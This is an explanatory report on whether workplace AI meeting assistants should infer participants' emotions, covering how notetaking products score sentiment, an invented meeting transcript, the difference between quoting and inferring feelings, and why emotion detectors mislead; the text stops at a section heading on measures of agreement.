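# Should Workplace AI Assistants Infer Colleagues' Emotions When Summarizing Meetings?

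## How AI meeting assistants work and where emotions enter their summaries

A meeting assistant, often called an AI notetaker, is software that records or transcribes a meeting and uses a language model to summarize it or answer questions about it. A language model is a program that generates text after training on a very large body of writing. *AI Transcription and Note-Taking Technologies*, by the employment law firm Littler, cites a 2025 survey of 1,000 professionals in which one in five said they frequently used AI to draft notes during meetings.

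These assistants write mostly about topics, decisions and tasks. Some also report how participants felt, either as a score on a dashboard or as a word such as "frustrated" in the summary. The participants are usually the reader's colleagues. They did not ask the assistant to describe them, and some never see the description. An assistant makes an emotion inference when it concludes that a person is in an emotional state they have not stated.

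### From the call to the summary

Suppose six people meet by video to review a late project. Dana, an engineer, says, "I've raised this deadline three times now" and speaks little for the rest of the hour.

A meeting assistant first has to capture the audio. Fireflies, a notetaker company, offers a browser extension, a phone app for in-person conversations, and a bot that joins the call as an extra attendee. Google Meet has built-in note-taking and shows every participant a pencil icon while it runs. But in *AI notetakers promise easy meeting recaps, but some professionals question their use*, Bussewitz (2026) reports for the Associated Press that some meeting software does not make a notetaker's presence clear, and that people may bring personal recording devices that others don't know about.

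Speech recognition then turns the sound into text. Fireflies advertises 95% accuracy. If that figure counts words, the transcript of a person speaking at 150 words a minute would have seven or eight wrong words every minute. Some errors are far more serious than others. The Star's *All those AI notetakers* (2026) gives the example of "does matter" becoming "doesn't matter".

Next, the software assigns each stretch of speech to a speaker. Many notetakers do this by computing a voiceprint, a profile of the acoustic features that distinguish a voice, and labelling the speakers "Speaker 1", "Speaker 2" and so on. Illinois law requires written notice and informed consent before anyone collects a voiceprint, but Chris Pluymers, a lawyer Bussewitz interviewed, said most companies using the tools have no procedure for this. If the software attributes one person's words to another, any later statistics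 about either of them will include the error.

The output is a transcript of what was said, with names and times attached. It leaves out Dana's tone of voice and facial expression unless another component has analysed them.

The language model condenses the transcript. In Google Meet, the notes can contain a summary, next steps, further details and a list of decisions, each marked Aligned, Needs Further Discussions, Disagreed or Shelved. "Disagreed" comes close to describing feelings, but it records positions that people took aloud, which anyone who was there can check.

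The host chooses who receives the notes, and the widest setting includes every invited guest, even those outside the organization. Google counts everyone on the calendar entry as invited, whether or not they attended. The document is stored in the organizer's Drive under the organization's retention policy, and the employer's administrator can set Google's default for sharing.

People can also ask an assistant questions during a meeting or long after it. Ask Gemini, a feature of Google Meet, draws on the live captions and on files that the user has permission to open. According to Google (2025), only the person who asked can see the answers, and the company doesn't store captions after the meeting ends. If someone asked how a colleague had taken some news, the colleague would probably never find out. When the feature launched in September 2025, Google (2025) warned that Gemini "can make mistakes,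 including about people". In May 2026, Google (2026) moved the prompt box to a more visible place.

Fireflies keeps more, and its customers can find the exact sentence and timestamp of something said on a call several months ago. They can also ask an assistant named AskFred about past meetings. Thorin Klosowski of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Bussewitz that text is much easier to search than video and cheaper to store. Once the notes include a sentence about Dana's mood, it is as easy to find as one about the budget.

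### Three points of entry

Emotion can enter this chain through a separate classifier for faces or voices, a sentiment score computed from the text, or the summarizing model's wording.

Read AI, another notetaker company, uses classifiers, which are programs that sort inputs into labels or scores, to analyze facial expressions, head movements, body language, the pitch, volume and intonation of speech, and the words people use. Smiles and nods raise its Sentiment score, while looking away and leaning back from the screen lower its Engagement score. If Dana had leaned back after her remark, her Engagement score would presumably have dropped, whether she was sulking, thinking or easing a sore back. Read AI says the scores come from "well-established methodologies and proprietary models" and gives no error rate alongside that description.

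A text-based score uses neither video nor the sound of the voice. Zoom sells one to companies that run contact centres, where staff handle customers' calls. Zoom's *Insights*, a guide for supervisors, explains that the score is based only on the transcript, with 50 as neutral and higher numbers as more positive. The software also generates a sentence or two to explain each rating. Dana's remark contains no emotion word, so a scorer like this might rate it neutral, or might rate it negative because of "three times now". The transcript may not show whether she was complaining or making a weary joke.

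The third route is the least visible because nobody asked for it. A model that has to compress an hour into a page needs verbs and adjectives for what people did. It could write "Dana said she had raised the deadline three times", which reports her remark. "Dana expressed frustration about the deadline" is about as long and reads smoothly, but it turns the remark into a state of mind. Researchers also build summarizers that track emotion on purpose, as in *Dialogue Summarization with Emotion Dynamics Using Topic- and Participant-Centric Decomposition* (2026). In this third route, the emotion word is a by-product of writing prose about people, and it is hard to switch off. When an administrator disables sentiment analysis in Zoom's contact-centre product, the scores, the trend chart and the generated explanations disappear, but Zoom does not list the conversation summary among what changes.

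The routes can also combine. Read AI's listing on Microsoft's marketplace advertises a transcript with key moments highlighted and summarized "based on content, engagement, and sentiment". A score computed from faces can then determine which moments a summary emphasizes, even if the summary contains no emotion words.

An emotion word implies more about a person than a sentiment score does. Some psychologists sort feelings into a few basic categories, typically anger, fear, disgust, sadness, happiness and surprise. Others rate every feeling on two scales, valence (how pleasant or unpleasant it is) and activation (how calm or stirred up the person is). Anger and fear are both unpleasant and highly activated, so the two scales alone cannot distinguish them. Boredom is also unpleasant, but low in activation. A score that runs from negative through neutral to positive is a coarse measure of valence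 and omits activation. Calling someone "frustrated" implies an unpleasant feeling, some agitation, and an obstacle that caused both, so it can be wrong in more ways than a score can.

### Which products score participants

Of four widely known products, Read AI goes furthest in measuring emotion. Its *Meeting metrics* lists sentiment, engagement and a separate score for each participant. Read AI grades anything above 80 as good and anything below 70 as poor, and participants can compare their own numbers with the meeting average. In the company's examples, a person with a sentiment of 82 and an engagement of 75 gets a participant score between the two, while a person with 88 and 89 gets 92, higher than either, because high engagement amplifies the result. Since the participant score combines sentiment with engagement, nobody can tell from it what a person felt.

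For meetings in the EU and the UK, Read AI uses "verbal cues only" and does not analyse faces or video. The company does not say whether those cues include pitch and intonation or only the words spoken, which matters because the EU bans inferring emotions at work from biometric data.

A guide that Fireflies updated in July 2026 describes a breakdown of each conversation's tone into positive, neutral and negative. An earlier version attributes the dashboard's statistics to a proprietary language-processing algorithm, but Fireflies gives little further detail about it. Ordinary users see figures for their own meetings. On the more expensive plans, a team administrator sees the sentiment split for each teammate, along with counts of filler words and monologues, and can export all the figures as a spreadsheet. The dashboard also compares each figure with the previous period, so an administrator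 could see that a teammate's tone had become more negative.

Zoom offers sentiment scores in specialized products. Its contact-centre software aggregates them by individual employee or by team, and lets administrators decide which scores count as "needs improvement". Its add-on for sales teams, Revenue Accelerator, mainly analyses the customer. Zoom lists "customer engagement and sentiment" among the insights it draws from transcripts, and according to Zoom's *ZRA User Experience*, sellers can follow a client's sentiment across conversations. The host can turn off the analysis for any meeting. Zoom's contact-centre software also calculates engagement, using talk-time ratio, response delays and how often the speaker changes. Read AI's engagement score also uses talk time but otherwise has little in common with Zoom's.

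Google lists no sentiment or engagement score among the sections of its Meet notes. But if an assistant has a free question box, users can type anything into it, including a question about a colleague's mood. Vendors can design their assistants to block such questions, as Microsoft does in its meeting assistant.

### Who has a stake in the record

People use the assistant to save time, and sometimes to learn how others reacted in a meeting. Read AI's *Read Use Cases* pitches the company's scores to presenters who want to see when an audience was engaged and when it lost interest, especially in calls too large to show every face. A user might also ask out of concern for a colleague. For example, someone who missed the project review may want to know whether to check on Dana.

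Dana, by contrast, wants the notes to represent her fairly, but she has little power to ensure that because she didn't write the request and doesn't control who gets the answer. She may also start controlling her facial expressions. Whizy Kim, writing for the business newsletter Tech Brew, describes "convincing a bot you're always cheerful" as an extra task that emotion-reading software gives workers.

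Readers who were absent depend on the summary most, because they have no memory of the meeting to check it against. *AI Notetakers* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, notes that people who were not there may open these records much later and for other purposes. Managers are among them, and Mayer Brown expects companies to rely on AI summaries in performance evaluations and internal investigations, although the models may omit nuance or mischaracterize context. A line about frustration that helped a teammate on Tuesday could later end up in Dana's annual review.

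The employer buys the tool, sets the defaults and carries much of the legal risk, but employers differ in what they want from it. Amy Dufrane, who heads the human resources certification body HRCI, told Bussewitz that companies should not use AI notetakers at all. Littler advises employers to disable high-risk features and set a policy on the role of AI-generated records in personnel decisions. Other employers want to hear more about their staff's feelings, and survey and "employee listening" companies serve them. In Human Resources Director's *Employee monitoring vs listening* (2026), Benjamin Granger of Qualtrics, one such company, argues that listening becomes monitoring when it is done in secret.

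### What the patents show

Patent filings give some idea of how far this interest extends. An August 2026 Financial Times column, published in The Irish Times as *Workplace mood monitoring tech may not be something to smile about* (2026), lists several from the past few years. Microsoft filed one for recording body language and expressions in meetings, Amazon one for tracking emotions by voice, and Nvidia one for inferring emotions from audio. According to the column, the office-rental company WeWork also once had a prototype that used cameras to look for happy workers and gave high scores even for uncomfortable smiles.

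Boyd and Andalibi (2023) quote a patent that proposes using data on employees' emotions to lay off underperformers and promote those with a positive attitude towards customers. The Daily Upside's *Snap Patent Brings Emotion Detection to Workplace Surveillance* attributes the same wording to Snap, the company behind Snapchat, and adds that the system could enter tiredness, stress, anger and "disrespect" in an employee's record.

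These patents are evidence of interest but only weak evidence of use, since most patents never become products, as the Financial Times column notes. The newest one on its list has little to do with offices. *Meta Patents AI Device That Tracks Your Emotions* (404 Media) describes a consumer wearable that would record its owner all day and suggest workouts to suit their mood. Amazon tried a similar product and dropped it in 2023, according to The Next Web's *Meta patented an AI system that listens to your voice all day* (2026). The features that Read AI and Fireflies already sell are better evidence of current practice than any of these filings. So is a Gartner estimate, cited in the Financial Times column, that nearly two-thirds of large US companies monitor their employees in some form. A mood score would add to the location logs, keystroke counts and screenshots that many employers already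 hold.

### The question

Suppose an AI assistant has a transcript, and perhaps audio and video, of a meeting that Dana attended. Dana may or may not have said how she felt, and she did not ask to have her feelings described. Someone else asks the assistant for a summary, or asks directly how Dana reacted to news she heard in the meeting. What may the assistant say about how she felt?

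## Quoting, describing and inferring an emotion

The kind of sentence an assistant uses partly determines what it may say about a colleague's feelings. A reader would need different evidence to check "Priya said she was frustrated", "Priya seemed frustrated" and "Priya was frustrated".

The transcript below is an invented example. Mei manages a software product, Ben writes code for it and Priya tests it.

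| Line | Speaker | Words |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mei | "Sales wants the release out this Friday. Can we commit to that?" |
| 2 | Priya | "I'd say no. The payment tests are still failing, and nobody is on call this weekend." |
| 3 | Ben | "They were failing last time too, and it went fine." |
| 4 | Priya | "It went fine because I fixed it on the Saturday. Let's do Tuesday." |
| 5 | Mei | "I know, but I've promised them Friday. We're going with Friday." |
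| 6 | Priya | "Fine. Ship it Friday. I'm sure it'll be great." [laughter] |
| 7 | Mei | "Thank you. I'm relieved, honestly." |
| 8 | Ben | "Priya's upset. I'll call her after this." |

After line 7, Priya posts a thumbs-up in the meeting's chat and leaves the call, so she doesn't hear Ben's last remark. The transcription software added the laughter tag without a name. The example doesn't specify what Priya felt. She might have been furious, amused or just tired of the subject.

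### Seven kinds of sentence

A summary of this meeting could contain any of these sentences, though not all of them would be true.

| Kind of sentence | Example | What would show it to be false | Who could correct it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quoted self-report | "Mei said she was relieved" | A recording in which she says no such thing | Anyone with the recording |
| Reported position | "Priya objected to the Friday date" | A transcript with no objection from her | Anyone with the transcript, and Priya on what she meant |
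| Described behaviour | "Priya raised her voice" | Audio in which her volume stays the same | Anyone who heard the call or has the audio |
| Hedged inference | "Priya seemed frustrated" | Very little, since she could seem so without being so | Nobody conclusively |
| Flat inference | "Priya was frustrated" | Priya's honest account of feeling something else | Priya |
| Judgement of character | "Priya is negative" | A long record of her conduct, and an agreed standard for "negative" | People who know her work could dispute it but not settle it |
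| Group mood | "The team was tense" | Members' own accounts, though it is unclear how many would be enough | Each member, but only about themselves |

Quoting a self-report makes a claim only about what someone said. "Mei said she was relieved" is true because she said so in line 7, even if she was only being polite. Priya never described her feelings, so "Priya said she was frustrated" would be false even if she was frustrated. If a model shortened Mei's sentence to "Mei was relieved", the summary would state as fact something that only Mei knows.

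Clinicians separate quotation from interpretation when they write up a patient's mental state. In StatPearls' *Mental Status Examination*, a training guide, "mood" is the patient's own description of their feelings, which the clinician asks for and quotes word for word. "Affect" is the clinician's interpretation of the patient's expression. If a patient says "great" while crying, the clinician records both and notes that they don't match. Priya also said "great", but she was talking about the release, and nobody had asked how she felt. The transcript also doesn't include her face or voice, which a reader would need to judge her affect.

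For the same reason, an assistant can't tell from the transcript whether Priya raised her voice. Someone with the audio could compare her volume in line 6 with lines 2 and 4, although she might have moved closer to the microphone. An accurate description can still mislead through what it includes and leaves out. "Priya left the call early" is true, but many readers will assume a motive, when she may have had another meeting. EU law similarly distinguishes detecting a smile from concluding that the person is happy.

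If the summary states an inference about Priya's emotions as fact, she has the most direct evidence of whether it is correct. Ben and Mei can say what they heard, but they have little basis for contradicting her if she says she was tired and not frustrated. To correct the summary, she would have to see it and then discuss her feelings with everyone who received it.

Judgements of character go furthest beyond what happened in the meeting. *Linguistic stereotyping in natural language* (Beukeboom, 2025) describes the Linguistic Category Model, in which the psychologists Semin and Fiedler rank descriptions of behaviour from concrete to abstract. "A hits B" describes one observable act. "A hurts B" interprets an act, since there are many ways to hurt someone. "A hates B" describes an unobservable mental state, and "A is aggressive" describes a trait. More abstract wording conveys more about a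 person's lasting qualities and less about the situation. It is also harder to verify and more likely to cause disagreement.

"Priya is negative" is at the abstract end of that scale, and the evidence for it here is two objections, both with reasons. The model fits emotion words less well. "Frustrated" is an adjective, the model's most abstract category, but it usually describes a state that passes within the hour.

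"The team was tense" has a different problem, because a team has no feelings apart from those of its members. Mei said she was relieved, and Ben said nothing about his own feelings. Only three people were in the meeting, so readers will probably work out whom the sentence is about, and writing "the team" does little to hide that it means Priya.

### Positions and feelings

Researchers who classify opinions in text distinguish stance, a person's position on something, from sentiment, the positive or negative feeling they express. *Stance Detection* (2023), a guide to classifying political beliefs, treats a stance as the answer a person would give to a proposition. "I'm voting for Joe Biden" shows a clear stance, but the speaker could be enthusiastic, or dejected and choosing the least bad option. "So excited to see Trump out of the White House!" combines a negative stance towards Trump with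 positive sentiment.

In *Assessing Sentiment of the Expressed Stance on Social Media*, Aldayel and Magdy (2019) compared stance and sentiment in posts about four topics and found that they were not closely aligned. Positive or negative language alone couldn't show which side a person was on. Meetings differ from social media, but stance and sentiment may align even less at work, where people have good reasons to object politely.

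In the invented meeting, Priya rejects a Friday release in line 2, proposes Tuesday in line 4 and gives way in line 6. An assistant can report all of that without inferring her feelings.

Some words can express either a position or a feeling. "Priya was concerned about Friday" could mean that she expected the release to fail or that she was anxious. *Structuring the Space of Perspectives* (2026) notes that a stance can be purely epistemic, meaning that it concerns what a person believes and has no emotional component. "Concerned" is often used this way in office English. One test is to imagine Priya adding, "I think it'll break, but that doesn't bother me." If "concerned" would still be accurate, it reports a position, and the assistant can write something more exact, such as "Priya warned that the payment tests are failing." "Happy with the plan" and "comfortable with the budget" are ambiguous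 in the same way. If Priya said "concerned" herself, the assistant could quote her and leave both readings open.

An assistant can also get a position wrong. "Priya agreed to Friday" might mean that she accepted Mei's decision or that she came to think it was right, and the transcript supports only the first reading. The labels in Google Meet's notes have the same problem, since "Aligned" would omit her two objections and "Disagreed" would omit that she accepted the decision.

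### Inference hidden in word choice

"Priya snapped that they could ship it on Friday" conveys that she was irritated without using an emotion word. *A Preliminary Investigation into Effects of Linguistic Abstraction*, which applied the Linguistic Category Model to spoken language, classifies "yell" as a descriptive verb and "tease" and "avoid" as interpretive ones. By the same distinction, "raised her voice" is descriptive, since anyone listening could confirm it, while "snapped" is interpretive, because a listener has to judge the speaker's temper before choosing the word.

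Replacing a reporting verb with "said" shows what the verb added. Replacing "shouted" removes a fact about volume that the recording could confirm, while replacing "snapped" removes a claim about Priya's temper. "Complained" and "grumbled" also make claims about the speaker's mood. "Sighed" is harder to classify, because a sigh is audible but writers mostly use the word to mean that someone was weary or fed up.

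Adverbs and set phrases can do the same. "Priya eventually came round" suggests that she resisted and was then won over. In the transcript, nobody persuades her, and Mei, who has already promised Friday, overrules her.

### Sarcasm, laughter and emojis

"I'm sure it'll be great" is the hardest line to summarize. "Priya expects the release to go well" is accurate if she meant it literally, but reverses her view if she was being sarcastic. Fox News warns readers that a notetaker can mistake sarcasm for a serious statement. But "Priya said sarcastically that it would be great" is also an inference, because it assumes what she intended.

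A transcript leaves out much of the evidence of a speaker's emotion. In *What Do Prosody and Text Convey?*, Yadavalli, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) estimated how much text and audio each reveal about a speaker's meaning, using speech from television and podcasts. For sarcasm and emotion, audio carried more than ten times as much information as text alone. That result applies to single sentences without their context, which can sometimes show what the speaker means. One of their examples, "I really love this place!", could be sincere or sarcastic, while praise for the smell of a dog that has been rolling in garbage is obviously sarcastic. On its own, Priya's remark resembles the first example. After lines 2 and 4 it looks more like the second, though she could also have been making a good-natured joke or trying to end the argument kindly.

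Current models can still misjudge sarcasm when they have the audio as well as the transcript. *When Models Hear What They Expect* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested two Qwen models on English sitcoms and Mandarin stand-up comedy. With audio added to the transcript, the larger model missed less sarcasm but wrongly flagged more remarks as sarcastic. On the English data, these extra false alarms amounted to nearly 10% of all samples.

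The errors clustered on speech with raised pitch and irregular pauses, although the sarcastic lines in the English data tended to be lower in pitch. When the researchers edited recordings to raise the pitch and add irregular pauses, the false alarm rate rose to as much as 60%. Ordinary speech would not produce a rate that high, but the test shows that the models relied on a stereotype of how sarcasm sounds. Comedy is also easier than a meeting in one respect, because performers want the audience to notice the sarcasm.

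The assistant can avoid the choice by quoting line 6 after Priya's objections, so that readers get the same words in the same order as the people in the meeting. If there is no room for the quotation, it can leave line 6 out and report her objections and Mei's decision.

The laughter tag supports even less, because it doesn't identify who laughed or why. Priya may have laughed at her own joke while Ben laughed out of discomfort. "The team joked about the release" would be a guess. "There was laughter after Priya's remark" is accurate, but few readers would need it.

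People choose emojis deliberately, so emojis are closer to statements than facial expressions are, but their meaning still varies. Priya's thumbs-up could express agreement, or it could mean only that she had read the messages. An assistant can safely write "Priya posted a thumbs-up", but not "Priya was pleased with the outcome". Software that converts emojis into their names can also add an emotion word by accident. One common laughing emoji is officially named "face with tears of joy", so "joy" would appear in the transcript even if the sender was only being polite.

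### When a colleague names the feeling

In line 8, Ben makes the inference himself. "Ben said that Priya was upset" accurately reports his words. The recording can confirm that he said this, but not that she was upset. "Priya was upset" presents Ben's opinion as fact. "Priya said she was upset" is worse, because it invents a self-report. *DIAL-SUMMER* (2026), a framework for finding errors in dialogue summaries, counts both speaker misattribution and changed meaning as forms of hallucination, or output that the source doesn't support.

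If the summary keeps Ben's name, readers can at least ask how he knew. Priya may have told him privately, or he may have heard line 6 and drawn his own conclusion. *The effect of source claims on statement believability and speaker accountability* compared statements in which speakers said they had seen something themselves, said they had heard it from someone else, or simply asserted it. When participants remembered a statement as seen or told, they tended to find it more believable if they held the speaker more accountable for it. The association was weak, and it was absent for statements they remembered as bare assertions, the kind of statement Ben made.

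Even with Ben's name attached, the sentence would reach people he wasn't talking to, and Priya had already left when he said it. The assistant can record the useful part of line 8, his promise, as a task without using an emotion word: "Ben will call Priya after the meeting."

### Whether hedging is enough

A hedge is a word or phrase that weakens a claim, such as "seemed", "perhaps" or "I think". If the writer doesn't know how Priya felt, "Priya seemed frustrated" is more honest than "Priya was frustrated", and readers notice the difference. *How authority affects social evaluations of negotiation words* found that hedges made speakers appear less knowledgeable, whatever their level of authority. *Hedges enhance memory but inhibit retelling* (2012) found that people who retold a conversation passed on hedged details less often than unhedged ones. Those details were precise quantities, however,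 and people are probably more tempted to repeat that a colleague was in a bad mood than to repeat a number.

Hedges also have social uses, such as protecting speakers from blame and softening bad news, according to *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, a review of the research. A doctor who thinks a tumour is probably malignant may call it "possibly" malignant, and patients who take the word literally can misunderstand. *Capturing Workplace Gossip as Dynamic Conversational Events* found that when members of care teams made clearly negative remarks about someone, they usually added a hedge such as "I think" or "I don't want to badmouth". These hedges don't make the judgement milder. In one example, the speaker says they don't want to attack anyone and then says that the care assistants don't do a decent job.

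"Seemed" is especially awkward when software writes it. If Ben says that Priya seemed upset, he is reporting an impression he formed in the meeting, and he can explain what gave it to him. An assistant with only the transcript has eight lines of text, but "seemed" suggests that it witnessed the meeting. The word also makes the assistant's sentence very hard to refute, because Priya may have seemed frustrated even if she says she felt fine.

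A developer could still test many such sentences together. Suppose an assistant wrote "probably frustrated" about 100 people, and 60 of them honestly said they weren't. "Probably" would then be too strong a word for the evidence. This result would help the developer improve the assistant, but it wouldn't correct what colleagues had already read about those 60 people.

Hedges may also disappear when someone summarizes the summary. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (Wake, Tsugawa and Amagasa, 2026) compared the transcripts of 74 Japanese medical videos with machine-written summaries. Conversational hedges, such as "maybe" and "I feel that", were about four-fifths less frequent in the summaries, while more formal hedges were slightly more frequent. Emotion words were about a fifth less frequent, so summarizing doesn't always add emotion. The summarizing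 model was small and is now old, and the videos weren't meetings, so these figures may not hold for current assistants.

The loss of qualifiers also varies between models. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025), summaries from six of ten models were significantly more likely than the original texts to state generalized conclusions, but those from the Claude models tested showed no significant difference. A meeting note may be summarized more than once, and if a manager asks for a digest of a whole quarter's notes, "seemed frustrated at times" could easily become "frustrated".

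A hedge is more useful when it applies to a person's words than to the person. "It was unclear whether Priya's last remark was serious" refers to a line that any reader can look up, and it attributes no feeling to her. "Priya seemed frustrated" is still an inference about her emotions, though a less confident one.

### Keeping the disagreement

Suppose the assistant's draft says, "Priya was frustrated about the date but eventually came round." A crude filter for inferred emotions might delete that sentence and leave "The team agreed to release on Friday", which omits the objection and misstates how the team reached its decision. Readers who missed the meeting need to know that Priya objected and why, especially if payments stop working on Saturday.

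The assistant could instead write: "Mei decided to release on Friday because she had promised it to sales. Priya argued for Tuesday because the payment tests are failing and nobody is on call this weekend. Ben said the last release went fine despite failing tests. Priya replied that this was because she fixed it on the Saturday. Ben will call Priya after the meeting." This version includes more of the disagreement than the draft, which used "frustrated" to indicate that something was wrong but didn't identify the problem. A reader can also check every sentence against the transcript.

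For *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (Asgari, Ying and colleagues, 2026), the researchers had the model Claude Opus write ten yes-or-no checks for judging summaries of chats and meetings, with separate checks for disagreement and feelings. A summary fails the first of these if it claims consensus the conversation doesn't show, or omits disagreement in a way that makes a claim false. To pass the second, it must reflect the emotional reactions participants expressed without adding feelings the conversation doesn't show. "The team agreed" fails the check on consensus, and the longer rewrite should pass both.

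The checklist doesn't define when a conversation shows a feeling, and some judges would think line 6 plainly shows frustration. In a later revision, the model added a check that summaries treat jokes and sarcasm as such. To apply that check to line 6, a judge must first decide whether Priya was joking. The revision as a whole also made the checklist much stricter, and the share of accurate summaries that passed fell from 78.4% to 54.9%.

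If Priya was close to resigning, the rewrite would leave that out. Readers would learn only that Mei had overruled her and that Ben planned to call her. But the transcript doesn't show whether she was close to resigning either, and Ben can ask her when he calls.

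## What would make an emotion inference correct

To check an assistant's claim that "Priya was frustrated," someone would need a record of the correct answer, which researchers call the ground truth. No recording can provide one for a feeling, so anyone who tests an emotion detector has to choose a substitute, and that choice strongly affects how accurate the detector appears.

### Felt, displayed and perceived emotion

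Felt emotion is what a person experiences. Displayed emotion is what they show, deliberately or not, and perceived emotion is what observers conclude from it. In line 6, Priya might feel furious, show amusement and strike Ben as upset. "Priya was amused" would then match what she showed and "Priya was upset" would match Ben's impression, but neither would describe what she felt.

Researchers usually measure felt emotion by self-report, and perceived emotion by asking several observers to label a recording or a text. Most large datasets contain only observers' labels. A model trained on these labels learns to predict what observers would say, and a high score on a test that uses the same kind of labels means the model agrees with the observers.

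People often misread each other even when the speaker is trying to convey an emotion. In *Label Authority in Speech Emotion Recognition*, Giordano, Giacomelli and colleagues (2026) analysed 6,902 clips of Italian speech in which speakers acted an emotion or a neutral state. A single listener identified the intended category 66% of the time, and the most popular answer among five listeners matched it 79% of the time. Because the speakers were acting, these figures don't show how well listeners can tell what a speaker feels.

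### When observers agree

Outside observers can agree with one another about a person's emotions without agreeing with that person. In *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (Labat, Demeester and Hoste, 2025), 179 people chatted with what seemed to be a customer-service bot, but a hidden human wrote the replies. The participants later labelled their own emotions in their first conversation, and three outside annotators also labelled emotions. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.61 among the annotators but averaged only 0.21 between the annotators and the participants.

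Gratitude shows how this can happen. The annotators agreed on it almost perfectly, at 0.96, probably because customers wrote "thank you". But in 56% of the cases where the customer or the annotator chose gratitude, only the annotator did. Mei also says "thank you" in line 7, and she may just be closing the discussion.

Agreement among observers shows that they respond to the same cue, but that cue may not accompany the feeling. If everyone wrongly reads Priya's dry delivery as anger, adding a hundred observers will only make the error look more certain. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019), a review of research on faces, notes that scientists often mistake this kind of agreement for accuracy. *A Case for Moving Beyond Verbal Labeling in Facial Expression Perception Research* makes a similar criticism of photograph databases in which a face counts as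 angry because most people call it angry. According to *Faking It Isn't Making It*, posed photographs can't test accuracy because the person had no inner emotion to compare with the observers' answers.

Agreement among listeners is still useful evidence of which emotion a speaker is deliberately displaying. In the Italian recordings, all five listeners gave the same answer for 1,792 clips, and that answer always matched the emotion the speaker was acting. But colleagues in a meeting rarely act out an emotion for the notetaker to identify.

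### What theories of emotion imply

Psychologists disagree about whether emotions have recognizable outward signs. The *Supplemental Material* (2019) to the review by Barrett and colleagues compares the main theories. Barrett developed one of them, the theory of constructed emotion, so a rival helped write the descriptions of the other theories.

Basic-emotion theories hold that anger, fear and a few other emotions each have a characteristic expression. Newer versions allow expressions to vary around a typical pattern. If these theories are right, an observer can often tell what someone feels from their expression, unless something interferes. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions* lists what the theories count as interference, including display rules (social norms about which emotions to show) and people's efforts to control their emotions. Both are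 common in offices, so emotions are hard to infer in a meeting even under the theory most favourable to emotion detection.

Appraisal theories explain emotions by how a person evaluates an event, such as whether it is new, pleasant or in the way of a goal. To infer Priya's feeling, an observer would need to know what the Friday release meant to her. It might ruin her weekend, or she might have booked the weekend off and expect Ben to fix the payments. The assistant can learn about the release from the transcript, but the transcript contains little about how it would affect her.

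According to constructionist theories, the brain assembles each instance of an emotion from past experience to suit the situation, so the same emotion can look very different from one occasion to the next. Priya might show her anger by joking on Friday and by going silent on Monday. A friend who knows her habits might still guess correctly, but a detector that applies one rule to everyone would often be wrong.

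Outward signs have some value as evidence of emotion under all of these theories, but the theories differ on how much an observer must know about the person and the situation to learn anything from a sign. An assistant usually has little information about either.

### Four tests for an outward sign

Barrett and colleagues set four tests that a facial movement must pass before anyone can treat it as the expression of an emotion. The same tests can apply to other signs. Dana, the engineer in the first example, went quiet after saying she had raised the deadline three times. Suppose a detector treats going quiet as a sign of frustration.

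Reliability, in this context, means that the sign usually appears when the emotion is present. Many frustrated people would have to go quiet. If half of them talk more instead, the detector will miss them. (Elsewhere, "reliability" often means that different raters give consistent answers.)

Specificity means that the sign rarely appears without the emotion. Dana may have gone quiet because she was reading email, had nothing to add or had lost her connection. In *I Didn't Know I Looked Angry*, a workplace study by Kaur, McDuff and colleagues (2022), webcam software mislabelled one tired participant's yawns as "surprise", presumably because both involve an open mouth and raised eyebrows. The researchers counted surprise as a positive emotion, so fatigue could have registered as a good mood.

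Generalizability means the pattern holds for other people and in other settings. A link between silence and frustration in one sales team might disappear in a meeting where half the participants are quiet because they are concentrating on following a second language.

To show that the detector's inferences are valid, the developer needs evidence that people are in the states it infers. The developer could ask participants to rate privately how they felt, then compare those ratings with the detector's output. Asking participants which of their colleagues had looked frustrated would be a poor substitute, because they may have inferred frustration from silence, just as the detector did.

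Barrett and colleagues say that studies of facial expressions almost never address validity. They found only weak reliability for the best-known expressions when people made them spontaneously. If a sign fails any of the tests, they recommend describing it neutrally, for example as a "scowl" rather than an "expression of anger". For Dana, the neutral description would be "Dana spoke little after raising the deadline", if the notes need to mention it at all.

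### Rare feelings and false alarms

A detector can do well on reliability and specificity and still be wrong most of the time it labels someone. Reliability is how often frustrated people show the sign, but a reader of the notes needs to know how often people labeled frustrated are actually frustrated. That depends on the base rate of frustration, which is how common it is.

Suppose a detector checks 1,000 cases, each covering one person in one meeting, and 50 of them involve real frustration. It catches 80% of those 50 and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. These rates are illustrative and don't describe any product.

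| | Frustrated | Not frustrated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled "frustrated" | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Not labelled | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The detector's precision is the share of its labels that are right, here 40 of 135, or about 30%. Its recall is the share of real cases it finds, here 40 of 50, or 80%. The F1 score combines the two and stays closer to the lower one. Here it is 2 × 0.296 × 0.80 / (0.296 + 0.80), or about 0.43.

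Ordinary accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, makes the detector look much better. It is right in 895 of 1,000 cases, so a vendor could truthfully advertise nearly 90% accuracy, even though software that never labeled anyone frustrated would be 95% accurate.

The detector would also do well by the scientific cut-offs that Barrett and colleagues adopt. They count rates of 70% to 90% as strong evidence for a link between an expression and an emotion, 40% to 69% as moderate and 20% to 39% as weak. The detector flags 80% of frustrated people and correctly doesn't flag 90% of the others, so both rates are in the strong range. But those cut-offs help scientists judge a theory about expressions in general, not how far to trust a label on one person.

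If 200 of the 1,000 cases involved frustration, the same detector would produce 160 correct labels and 80 false ones, so two-thirds would be right. Its labels would therefore be more reliable in a crisis meeting, where frustration is more common, than in a routine one. Most work conversation is probably closer to routine. In the customer-service chats, Labat and colleagues counted 1,219 neutral labels, 190 for annoyance and 103 for anger, even though the hidden operators were trying to make some conversations end unhappily.

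False alarms also add up within a meeting. If seven calm people attend, the chance that the detector wrongly flags none of them is 0.9⁷, or about 48%, so the chance of at least one false label is about 52%. This assumes the errors are independent. If a bad microphone makes everyone sound angry, false labels will cluster, leaving more meetings with none and some with several.

### Measures of agreement

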